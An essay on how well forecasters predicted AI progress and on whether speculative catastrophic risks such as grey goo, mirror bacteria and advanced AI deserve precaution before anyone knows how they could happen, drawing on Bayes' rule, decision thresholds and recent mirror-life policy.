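The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans at most tasks by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that he had been too cautious. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

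Todd gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so he often guessed halfway between the two. He also hadn't appreciated that on this sort of curve a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Someone who expects equal gains in percentage points will keep underestimating the next result.

Superforecasters and the public made less accurate forecasts than Todd, and AI researchers also underestimated the speed of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

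Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey whose median respondent expected a result of 40 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The actual result was 40.7 percent. The respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but close on several other benchmarks. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and the worst errors came from people who forecast further ahead.

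Some people expected AI to advance faster than it did. By Todd's account, the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions for the year ahead, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Bold forecasts about AI fail quite often, but over the past few years confident claims that a capability was distant have done worse.

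### From capability to catastrophe

These scores all concern what AI systems can do or how much money they make. Predictions about the economic effects have done less well. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who said AI would improve very quickly were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so the cautious view has been right on this point so far.

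Nobody has scored a forecast of extinction. The scores on AI capability forecasts bear only on how soon dangerous systems might arrive. The tournament gives a rough idea of how much that timing matters to estimates of extinction risk. After it ended, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. According to Hadshar, under that assumption the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 percent to 6 percent among the experts.

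A superforecaster who concludes from the last few years that such AI is coming should therefore estimate the risk of extinction at about four times what they did before. The experts' estimate would still be six times as high as the superforecaster's, compared with nine times before. These ratios are approximate because the question about extinction differed slightly between the two rounds. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after the technology arrives. Accuracy on the short-run questions doesn't settle it either, because the institute found no significant correlation between that accuracy and people's views on long-run risk.

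### Failed predictions of doom

People who warn of catastrophe also have a bad record. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return and the world would end by 22 October 1844. The broadcaster Harold Camping chose 21 May 2011, then moved the date to October. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. That decade had terrible famines, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted.

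Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's view that the forecasts of people who fear AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock blames their habit of treating politics and culture as stable and predictable, which is in effect a constancy assumption. This may be a fair description of their politics, but it is hard to reconcile with Todd's scores for their technical forecasts, in which *AI 2027* was among the most accurate. One of that scenario's two endings has AI wiping out humanity, but not before 2030, so no one can judge it yet.

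Failed prophecies are a good reason to give less weight to the next prophet. How far they should lower the estimate of the hazard itself is a separate matter, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after a warning = odds before it × P(warning | hazard near) / P(warning | hazard not near).

Suppose a hazard has a 2 percent chance of arriving within some period. If people are three times as likely to issue a warning when the hazard is near, the warning raises the chance to 5.8 percent. If they are equally likely to issue it either way, the chance stays at 2 percent. A long history of false alarms is a reason to treat a new warning more like the second case. A warning would lower the chance only if warnings were less common when the danger was real, which would be strange. So someone who has learned to ignore such warnings should return to the estimate that the other evidence supports. Failed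 prophecies such as Miller's, which he calculated from the Book of Daniel, don't supply that evidence for a new technology such as engineered viruses.

Ehrlich's failed prediction is more instructive because it had both precedents and a known mechanism. Famines had happened many times, and population growth could cause more by outpacing the food supply. His mistake was to assume that farming would stay much the same. Plant breeders had already developed high-yield wheat and rice, farmers in Asia adopted them quickly, and food production grew faster than the population. A sceptic in 1968 could have made a strong case against him by citing those crops. A sceptic who cited only Miller's failed prediction would have reached the same conclusion, but by luck.

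## Whether a risk deserves attention before anyone knows how it could happen

The dismissal ends by concluding that people can set a hazard aside because it is unlikely to happen soon. A low probability alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the stakes and the effort that precautions require also matter. The main reason to set an unlikely hazard aside is that people could spend the same effort on something else.

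### The case for waiting

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to a habit in writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Writers would start with an "if", such as that machines might one day read minds, and go on to a "then", such as the need to protect mental privacy. In doing so, they treated an improbable development as something that demanded immediate attention. Some even argued that since research might one day abolish ageing, anyone who objected to that research was complicit in murder.

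Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, which these debates waste on incredible futures while present developments go unexamined. He adds that people may still be unable to build much of what the laws of nature allow. He considers the debate over global warming a better model. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

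He also describes a more patient approach, in which ethicists wait until a particular problem appears. After some years, a real problem emerged in nanotechnology, the possible toxicity of very small particles, and people then debated how to govern that risk. Waiting made sense there because people could still study and regulate the particles once they knew about the problem.

Nordmann's rule requires someone to judge which futures are credible, and some of his own judgements look worse in hindsight. One of his examples was a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that if progress continued at a similar rate, the devices might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that any such trend existed.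 In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. These implants decode attempts to speak, not thoughts, so they don't undermine his doubts about mind-reading.

Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false. He took this as a leap from "not certainly impossible" to "equally likely". This reading is harsh because Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility, but Nordmann was right that the passage gave no evidence for any particular probability. He called the prospect incredible, which few people would do now.

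In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache accepted that ethicists can waste effort, but argued that avoiding speculation is a poor way to prevent this. She recommended choosing issues by their importance instead, since some present-day issues are trivial and some speculative ones concern things that people value enormously. This seems right, but a ranking by importance still needs some estimate of probability, because otherwise the most horrible scenario would always come first.

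The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who worry about existential risk get its probability wrong. In *Epistemics (Part 6)* (2023), he cites the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He says it isn't enough to show that such a claim is physically possible, not ruled out by present evidence, or suggested by a few considerations. Bayes' rule supports the maxim. If a claim starts with a probability of one in a million, evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises that probability only to about one in 1,000.

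It is hard to decide which claims start that low. Thorstad said in *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that by "extraordinary" he just means implausible, and that disputes over which claims are implausible mostly come down to people's starting assumptions.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) applies his standard to Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. Ord describes laboratory leaks, the falling cost of biotechnology and a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists. Thorstad replies that none of this shows that anyone could make a germ capable of permanently ending civilisation. He quotes an expert who concluded that the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

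He is right that Ord's evidence does not lead to a figure of 1 in 30. But his own low starting estimate relies partly on the record of natural disease, which is known to have wiped out only one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Although that record is good evidence about natural germs, applying it to engineered ones takes the constancy assumption for granted.

### The risks that nobody can examine

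Thorstad also complains that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks", which he calls regression to the inscrutable. He argues that as researchers find that asteroids, volcanoes and climate change are unlikely to end humanity, effective altruists shift their worry to future AI and future biotechnology, where nobody can check it. Pierson suggested to him that this is to be expected, because people can rule out only the risks they can study.

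The remaining risk can become concentrated in hazards that nobody can examine simply because researchers have ruled out the others. Suppose people give each of ten independent hazards a 2 percent chance, so the chance of at least one occurring is 18 percent. Researchers then study eight and find the danger negligible. The two that nobody can examine still have a 2 percent chance each, or 4 percent together, and now account for all the remaining risk. It would be a mistake to raise each of them to nearly 10 percent to keep the total at 18.

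Thorstad agrees that any substantial risk must now come from the obscure hazards, but he thinks estimates for these should fall as well. That is reasonable if the same people guessed all ten numbers in the same way, since eight failures would suggest that they guess too high. But if we have learned only that large asteroids seldom hit the Earth, we have no reason to lower our estimate of the risk from viruses, which doesn't depend on asteroid orbits.

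Thorstad also argues for waiting because people who act early may choose the wrong target. Pierson and Gibert asked him about someone in 1930 who could see that new technologies would bring profound dangers but could not say which. Thorstad imagined a foundation that stopped feeding people during the Depression to protect the future. He said it would not have known what to do, and rich Americans of the time might well have chosen eugenics.

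He compared the search for real dangers to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the searcher has to recognise a needle and avoid mistaking hay for one. Suppose that one of 1,000 proposed hazards is real, and that experts would recognise a real hazard 90 percent of the time but wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. They would flag about 50 false hazards, and fewer than 2 percent of their warnings would be correct. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why even fairly good judges may be wrong about most of the hazards that worry them.

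### The case for starting early

A warning with a 2 percent chance of being correct may still deserve a response. The philosopher Huw Price, a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, holds that the worse an outcome would be, the lower the probability that people may ignore. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *V*. If *p* is the probability of the loss, the precaution is worth taking when

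*p* > *C*/(*rV*).

Doubling the possible loss halves the minimum probability that justifies a precaution. If a precaution is worth taking against a 1 in 100 chance of a million deaths, it is also worth taking against a 1 in 800,000 chance of eight billion deaths, because the expected number of deaths is 10,000 in both cases.

By this standard, even Thorstad's view of existential risk does not justify ignoring it. He is reluctant to give a number, but Pierson and Gibert report that, if pressed, he would go a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's total of 1 in 6 for this century, which is around 1 in 600. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would mean about 13 million expected deaths among people alive today. Thorstad can still argue that the money would do more good against malaria, but the low probability alone does not show this. He would have to compare what each precaution achieves.

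Price's principle becomes harder to apply when the probabilities are tiny. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that if a credible view of the future implies extremely high stakes, a 1 percent chance that the view is correct is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad objects in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, that people often pick the 1 percent without any evidence for it. He invents a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, which nobody should give a 1 percent chance, however bad it would be. The probability also shrinks quickly when an argument relies on several such claims. If it needs six independent claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, it has only a one in a trillion chance of being right.

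Chappell replied in the comments that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting assumptions as the default. He also pointed out that people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. Both men have a point, because anyone who estimates the risk needs to give a reason, whether the estimate is 1 percent or one in a trillion.

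Another response is to ignore every probability below some cutoff. Reflective Altruism lists three proposals: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and one in two million billion from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The highest is 20 billion times the lowest, so agreeing to use a cutoff does little to settle which hazards people may ignore.

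A few people can study a hazard for a year at very little cost, and they may find it impossible. Three physicists, for example, wrote the 1946 report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Nordmann and Thorstad are much more persuasive about large programmes than about a study of that size.

### Waiting for a signal

People who advise waiting usually expect some later event to show that it is time to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that there would be no such event for advanced AI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

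Yudkowsky thinks that the students with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected each advance in AI to be more like smoke. Some experts would find it alarming, others would explain it away, and there would never be a moment when everyone agreed that it was time to act.

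Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see the technology coming. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first reactor. At a conference where well-known AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no system would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. The second prediction held for its two years, but a system had passed 90 percent by the end of 2019.

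The argument is strong against waiting for experts to agree. The discovery of fission was as clear a sign as physicists could have had, and many of them still expected a bomb to take another generation. But the argument does not show that people should start now, because a lack of alarms is just as compatible with a hazard that is a century away or impossible.

People can also create an alarm where none exists by deciding in advance how they will respond to a particular test result or discovery. This works best when somebody knows the mechanism, because otherwise nobody can be sure what the alarm should detect.

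### The timing test

Yudkowsky had a reasonable request for people who prefer to wait. They should have a schedule that says what people will need to do, and how long before the hazard arrives they will need to start. To draw one up, they need to compare three lengths of time. *L* is the lead time, from mechanism to hazard. *D* is the delay before the people who must prepare hear of the mechanism and agree to act. *R* is the time they need to prepare. Waiting for a mechanism is safe only if

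*L* > *D* + *R*.

The dismissal says nothing about any of these, however low it puts the chance of the hazard.

Suppose a hazard has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within some period if nobody prepares. Preparation takes eight years and, if people finish in time, prevents 60 percent of the risk. News of a mechanism takes a year to have an effect, so people need nine years of warning. Nobody knows the lead time, but 20 months, 6.5 years, 12 years and 20 years seem equally likely. (The first two are roughly the lead times of the hydrogen bomb and the fission bomb.) Half of these are too short. If people wait for the mechanism, the chance of catastrophe is

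5% × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 3.5 percent.

If they could prepare equally well today, it would be 2 percent. But people who don't know the mechanism can't, and they might build the wrong defences, as Thorstad warns. Suppose that general preparation made today prevents only 20 percent of the risk, and that specific preparation after the discovery still prevents 60 percent of what remains, if that preparation comes in time.

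| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Never prepare | 5.0% |
| Prepare in general now, do nothing later | 4.0% |
| Wait for a mechanism, then prepare | 3.5% |
| Prepare in general now, then specifically | 2.8% |

On these numbers, someone who had to choose between general preparation now and specific preparation later should wait, even though waiting fails the timing test half the time. Doing both is better if the extra 0.7 percentage points are worth the cost. On average, that gain would save seven lives in a disaster that would otherwise kill a thousand people, and 56 million in one that would otherwise kill eight billion.

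Early work can also shorten the preparation itself. If people could prepare in five years instead of eight, they would need six years of warning, and only the 20-month lead time would be too short. The chance of catastrophe under the waiting policy would fall from 3.5 to 2.75 percent, slightly lower than in the best row of the table. For example, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Researchers had already spent years developing the method behind it without knowing which virus they would use it against.

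If general preparation were cheap, it would be worthwhile even at probabilities much lower than 5 percent, a figure a sceptic may find far too high. With a starting probability of one in a million and everything else the same, it would still save about 1,100 lives on average when eight billion are at stake. But anyone can think of a hundred hazards and give each of them one chance in a million.

### Disasters without limit

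Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studied mere possibility arguments, which rest only on the fact that something could happen. He thinks they are sometimes reasonable. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and is about to pull the trigger against his own head for fun, it is sensible to warn him that it might be loaded, even with no reason to think so, because he would lose nothing of value by putting it down.

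Such arguments are usually weaker because people can make an unlimited number of them. Almost any action, or inaction, could start a quarrel that eventually leads to war. Hansson warns that people may consider only the possibilities that someone happens to have mentioned, or choose the ones that support what they already believe. He proposes two tests.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite outcome that is at least as plausible and matters at least as much. For example, insect-sized flying robots might make military attacks easier, but they might also make war less likely by helping countries watch one another. A critic might answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender might reply that the robots could help find terrorists. Hansson leaves this dispute open. He values the test because it makes both sides state their assumptions.

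The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but any useful new technology developed instead might do the same, so the fear is not a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. The same test applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap ways to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, and until someone outlines a solution, the possibility is not a reason to favour either.

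Both tests apply only when nobody has better information. If there is evidence that one outcome is more likely than its opposite, people should use that evidence. An equally plausible opposite outcome cancels an argument without reversing it.

Some possibilities pass both tests, and Hansson gives three marks of the ones to take most seriously: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. These marks make sense because people have no record of a novel hazard to learn from, and they can't try something on a small scale if its effects have no limits. A small disturbance to a balanced system, such as an ecosystem, can also have large effects that are hard to predict.

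In *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies*, Hansson (2011) turned these ideas into a five-step procedure. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions, then ask scientists to make them more specific or refute them. Next they apply the two tests and judge how serious the surviving possibilities are. Finally, they look for a course of action they could defend in retrospect.

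The table applies the tests to several possible disasters, some of them from earlier sections.

| Possible disaster | What the tests do with it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary action leads by accident to a world war | Remove it, since inaction could do the same |
| Dropping a pencil destroys the world | Remove it, since *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous |
| A collider destroys the Earth | Remove most of it, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions anyway, but leave the worry about slow-moving products |
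| Advanced AI ends humanity | Cancel the bare possibility, since AI might also prevent a catastrophe, but leave any more specific argument |
| Somebody releases an engineered germ that spreads without limit and resists every known treatment | Leave it, with all three marks of seriousness |

Hansson's tests are for deciding whether to go ahead with a technology, and are less useful for deciding whether to study one. If AI might either end humanity or save it, the two possibilities cancel out as reasons for or against building it, but both are reasons to study it.

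### Summoning demons

On the blog where *Don't Worry* appeared, Sandberg considered the much sillier risk that somebody might summon an army of demons that ends the world. Most scientists would give this a probability close to zero, but they should not say exactly zero, because then no evidence could change their minds.

But many people believe in dangerous demons, and they might know something that the scientists don't. If a scientist who puts the probability near zero moves 1 percent of the way towards a believer's certainty, the new probability is about 1 percent. That is far too high to ignore, so the scientist has to investigate demons, and then the next conspiracy theory for the same reason.

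The scientist doesn't have to take that first step. Under Bayes' rule, other people's beliefs, like their warnings, are evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would be less common if the claim were false. People have believed in many spirits that can't all exist, so belief in demons would probably be widespread even if demons didn't exist. Sandberg considers a similar reply and finds it bold to be so certain that a common belief is wrong. But a scientist can allow for some doubt and still put the probability far below 1 percent.

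He also looked for a probability below which people could ignore any threat to the world. One in 10 billion might be reasonable if only people alive today count, because it corresponds to less than one expected death. Including the 10^46 or more people who might live in the future lowers the threshold to one in 10^46, and nobody could investigate every story whose probability might exceed that.

Sandberg's practical answer is to start with the largest risks and work down. Demons would come up fairly early because so many people believe in them, but the investigation would be short, because even believers generally expect God or fate, rather than a careless demonologist, to end the world. Further down, the list of small, odd risks with a few supporters each would be endless, and investigating them could use up any amount of effort.

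He suggests getting rid of many of these strange ideas at once by reasoning backwards. People can start with the disaster and ask what would have to happen for it to occur. To cause human extinction, something would have to reach everyone, including submarine crews and people on remote islands, or destroy something everyone needs, such as several years of harvests. It would also have to keep working while people tried to stop it.

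These conditions rule out most imagined disasters without anyone having to examine each one. A poison would have to be delivered everywhere, and a bomb's effects would have to spread around the world. But something that copies itself can reach a great many people from a single starting point. That is a reason to study a self-copying technology before anyone can say exactly how it would kill, without assuming that it could.

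## Self-replicating machines, mirror bacteria and advanced AI

Three proposed hazards have the feature that Sandberg's backwards reasoning picks out, because each could spread by copying itself. They are microscopic machines that build more of themselves, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and advanced AI, whose software can run on any number of computers at once. Sceptics have dismissed all three on the grounds that nobody knows how the disaster could happen. Four questions help in judging these dismissals:

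- In which sense is a mechanism lacking?
- Which features of the world does the dismissal hold fixed?
- Does nature or physics limit the danger?
- How much warning are people likely to get?

### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, brought nanotechnology to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines far smaller than a cell that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right places. One assembler alone would be uselessly slow. The chemist Richard Smalley later worked out that, at a billion atoms a second, it would need 19 million years to put together 6 × 10^23 atoms, which is 12 grams of carbon. Drexler's solution was for assemblers to build more assemblers. If each one makes a copy in 1,000 seconds, a single machine becomes

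2^(*t*/1,000)

machines after *t* seconds. Ten hours is 36 doublings, or nearly 69 billion machines. By Drexler's reckoning, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days if they didn't run out of chemicals first.

He feared that some replicators might use living things as raw material. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

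Ordinary bacteria prove that microscopic replicators can exist, and *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, nearly as fast as Drexler's example. Yet bacteria have lived on Earth for more than three billion years without consuming the biosphere, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. This is good evidence about anything built like a bacterium, but weaker evidence about machines, since natural selection produces only designs that are a few small changes away from an organism that already works.

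Physics sets a firmer limit, because replicators need energy and give off heat. Robert Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), calculated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would be easier to detect from their heat, so any that could consume it in days would hardly go unnoticed. However, even 20 months is not long to build a defence from nothing.

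Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that several atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, so a machine would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because some atoms would bond to a finger and stay there.

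Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule in position and let it react by ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do in cells. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange in December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said enzymes need water and nobody could use them to make steel or silicon chips. When he asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind instead, Drexler described a factory in which small machines would pass molecular parts along conveyor belts. Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children with a monster that would never exist.

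Smalley's argument about fingers had the same weakness as Harrington's about uranium. It ruled out one arrangement, and he treated it as ruling out all of them. His question about the chemistry was better, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations, not an experiment. In the same year, physicists at Osaka University used only mechanical force from the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and press another into the gap. Drexler needed steps of this kind, but an assembler would have to perform billions of them, with several kinds of atom and almost no mistakes.

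In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were more careful than Smalley. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. They noted that nobody knew how to make a mechanical machine of any size that could reproduce by itself. This was an accurate description of what people knew in 2004.

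By then Drexler had changed his view of the danger. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanotechnology industry would not need free-living replicators. A factory of fixed machinery could make products, including more factories, from chemicals its owner supplied, and it could not move about or feed on natural materials. Somebody could still build a dangerous replicator, but it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it. Phoenix and Drexler wanted it banned, but they worried more about weapons, which would be easier to build and would attract more money.

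### Right, but for which reason?

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that can copy itself from materials it finds in nature. In 2021 American researchers described xenobots, clumps of frog cells that push loose cells together into new clumps, but someone has to put the loose cells in the dish. If someone had predicted every January since 1987 that grey goo would not arrive within three years, all 37 predictions whose three years have ended would have been right. If each prediction had covered 20 years instead, all 20 whose periods have ended would have been right.

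The predictions came true, but that does not confirm every reason people gave for them. Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible remains untested because hardly anyone has tried to build one. The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in *A Matter of Size* (2006) and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurate such manufacturing might become.

The Royal Society's reasons have held up better. Too many of the parts needed for a goo machine are missing, and hardly anyone wants one. The machine would have to break down natural materials, make all its own components from them, power itself and survive outdoors. If these abilities are independent, the chance of someone achieving all of them soon is the product of several small probabilities, as in Davidson's calculation with missing parts. The lack of motive that Phoenix and Drexler describe lowers that chance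 further.

If Smalley was right, people can dismiss grey goo forever. If they can dismiss it only because the necessary parts and motives are missing, that could change, and they should reconsider if somebody builds a working molecular factory. There would probably be years of warning, because such a factory would be hard to overlook and turning it into a free-living replicator would take a lot more work.

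### Mirror bacteria

Nobody would have to design a mirror bacterium from scratch, because ordinary bacteria already provide a working model. Many molecules come in two forms that, like a left and a right hand, have the same parts in the same order but can't be rotated to match. This property is called chirality, or handedness. Roberts's *Mirror Microbes* gives the example of carvone, which smells of mint in one form and of caraway in the other.

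Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things nearly always use only one. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed. If it were alone and had suitable food, it would live exactly as the original does. It would interact differently with other life, because enzymes, immune cells and viruses recognise molecules by their shape, roughly as a glove fits one hand. For instance, people can taste mirror-image glucose but can't digest it.

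Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium. It changes a few molecules at a time, and the cell has to keep working after each change. A bacterium with one reversed protein among thousands of ordinary ones would gain nothing from it, so no series of small improvements leads to a cell with everything reversed. The World Health Organization (WHO) also concludes in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life cannot arise from existing life.

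The absence of mirror bacteria therefore doesn't show that they would be harmless, just as a lack of accidents before something is invented doesn't show that it is safe. The argument from nature that worked against polywater doesn't apply to them. If biologists found mirror microbes living harmlessly in a pond, sceptics would have the natural experiment they now lack.

Most scientists who had considered mirror life used to think it would barely interact with us and would therefore be harmless, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. A group writing in *Science* warned in 1992 that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, but for three decades nobody examined the risk thoroughly. In 2018, 80 or 90 researchers discussed making mirror cells at a workshop, and "not one of us thought this was a bad idea," the synthetic biologist John Glass says in DeMarco's *Mirror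 Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The next year the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards such cells (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The researchers had seen that a mirror bacterium could make little use of our molecules, but they had missed that our defences could barely act on the bacterium's molecules.

### The warning of December 2024

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that mirror bacteria could be dangerous. The 38 scientists included people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first been sceptical of the danger. They pointed out that bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and that the immune system normally clears them. It might largely fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply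 until they killed the host. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would find less food than ordinary bacteria do, but they could still use nutrients that have no handedness.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not trust safeguards, because laboratories have accidents and other people could remove any weakness the makers had built in. New drugs might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat the world's ecosystems. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

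Researchers judged that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. According to DeMarco, researchers estimate that it would take ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. If we take that range literally, count from the end of 2024 and treat every year in it as equally likely, the chance that somebody makes a mirror bacterium is zero by the end of 2034 and 50 percent by the end of 2044, provided nobody stops the work.

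Some biologists think the alarm about mirror bacteria is overdone. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that the bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so far in advance. Other researchers point out that glycans, the sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, vary in handedness between species, so immune systems might be better prepared than the warning implies. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-sustaining cell from its parts, and some chemists who make mirror molecules fear that rules against such a distant hazard will stop useful work.

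Researchers can check some of this without making anything dangerous. According to Ireland, early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wants laboratories to look at the immune system next.

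In the meantime, suppose a reader thinks that Ellington is 90 percent likely to be right. If somebody has a 25 percent chance of making a robust mirror bacterium within 20 years, and it then has a 50 percent chance of escaping, the reader should still put the chance of catastrophe at

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1,

or about 1 in 80. The numbers are invented, and a reader with more faith in containment would get a lower figure. But the precaution is unusually cheap, because mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. It gets more expensive as a ban reaches further back into ordinary research. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by scientists in Singapore.

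### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Official responses have mostly tried to separate mirror molecules from organisms that reproduce. Experts at a roundtable in January 2025, chaired by Britain's chief scientific adviser, called for a clear distinction between the two. The UK government's notes of the meeting, *Mirror life* (2025), are not government policy. At the Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference that year, participants signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

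In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and called for international guardrails well before anyone could make it. The American National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) covers synthetic cells more broadly and found that they do not generally bring new categories of risk. It treated a mirror microbe as a hypothetical case in which discussion of the rules may need to begin before the technology exists.

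The firmest decision came on 20 July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appears in a footnote to the definition of dangerous research and covers only federal money. Stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Scientists discussed governance again in Singapore that September, but no binding global ban exists.

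These decisions matter for the dismissal because people can now avoid the hazard only by choosing not to create it. Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist whom Roberts interviewed, says that "the default path of technological progress" leads closer to mirror life, since researchers develop most of the necessary tools for other reasons. Nobody was developing the missing parts of a goo machine for other reasons. A motive for building mirror life is also easier to imagine. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass can picture a drug company promising to build it and keep it safely contained.

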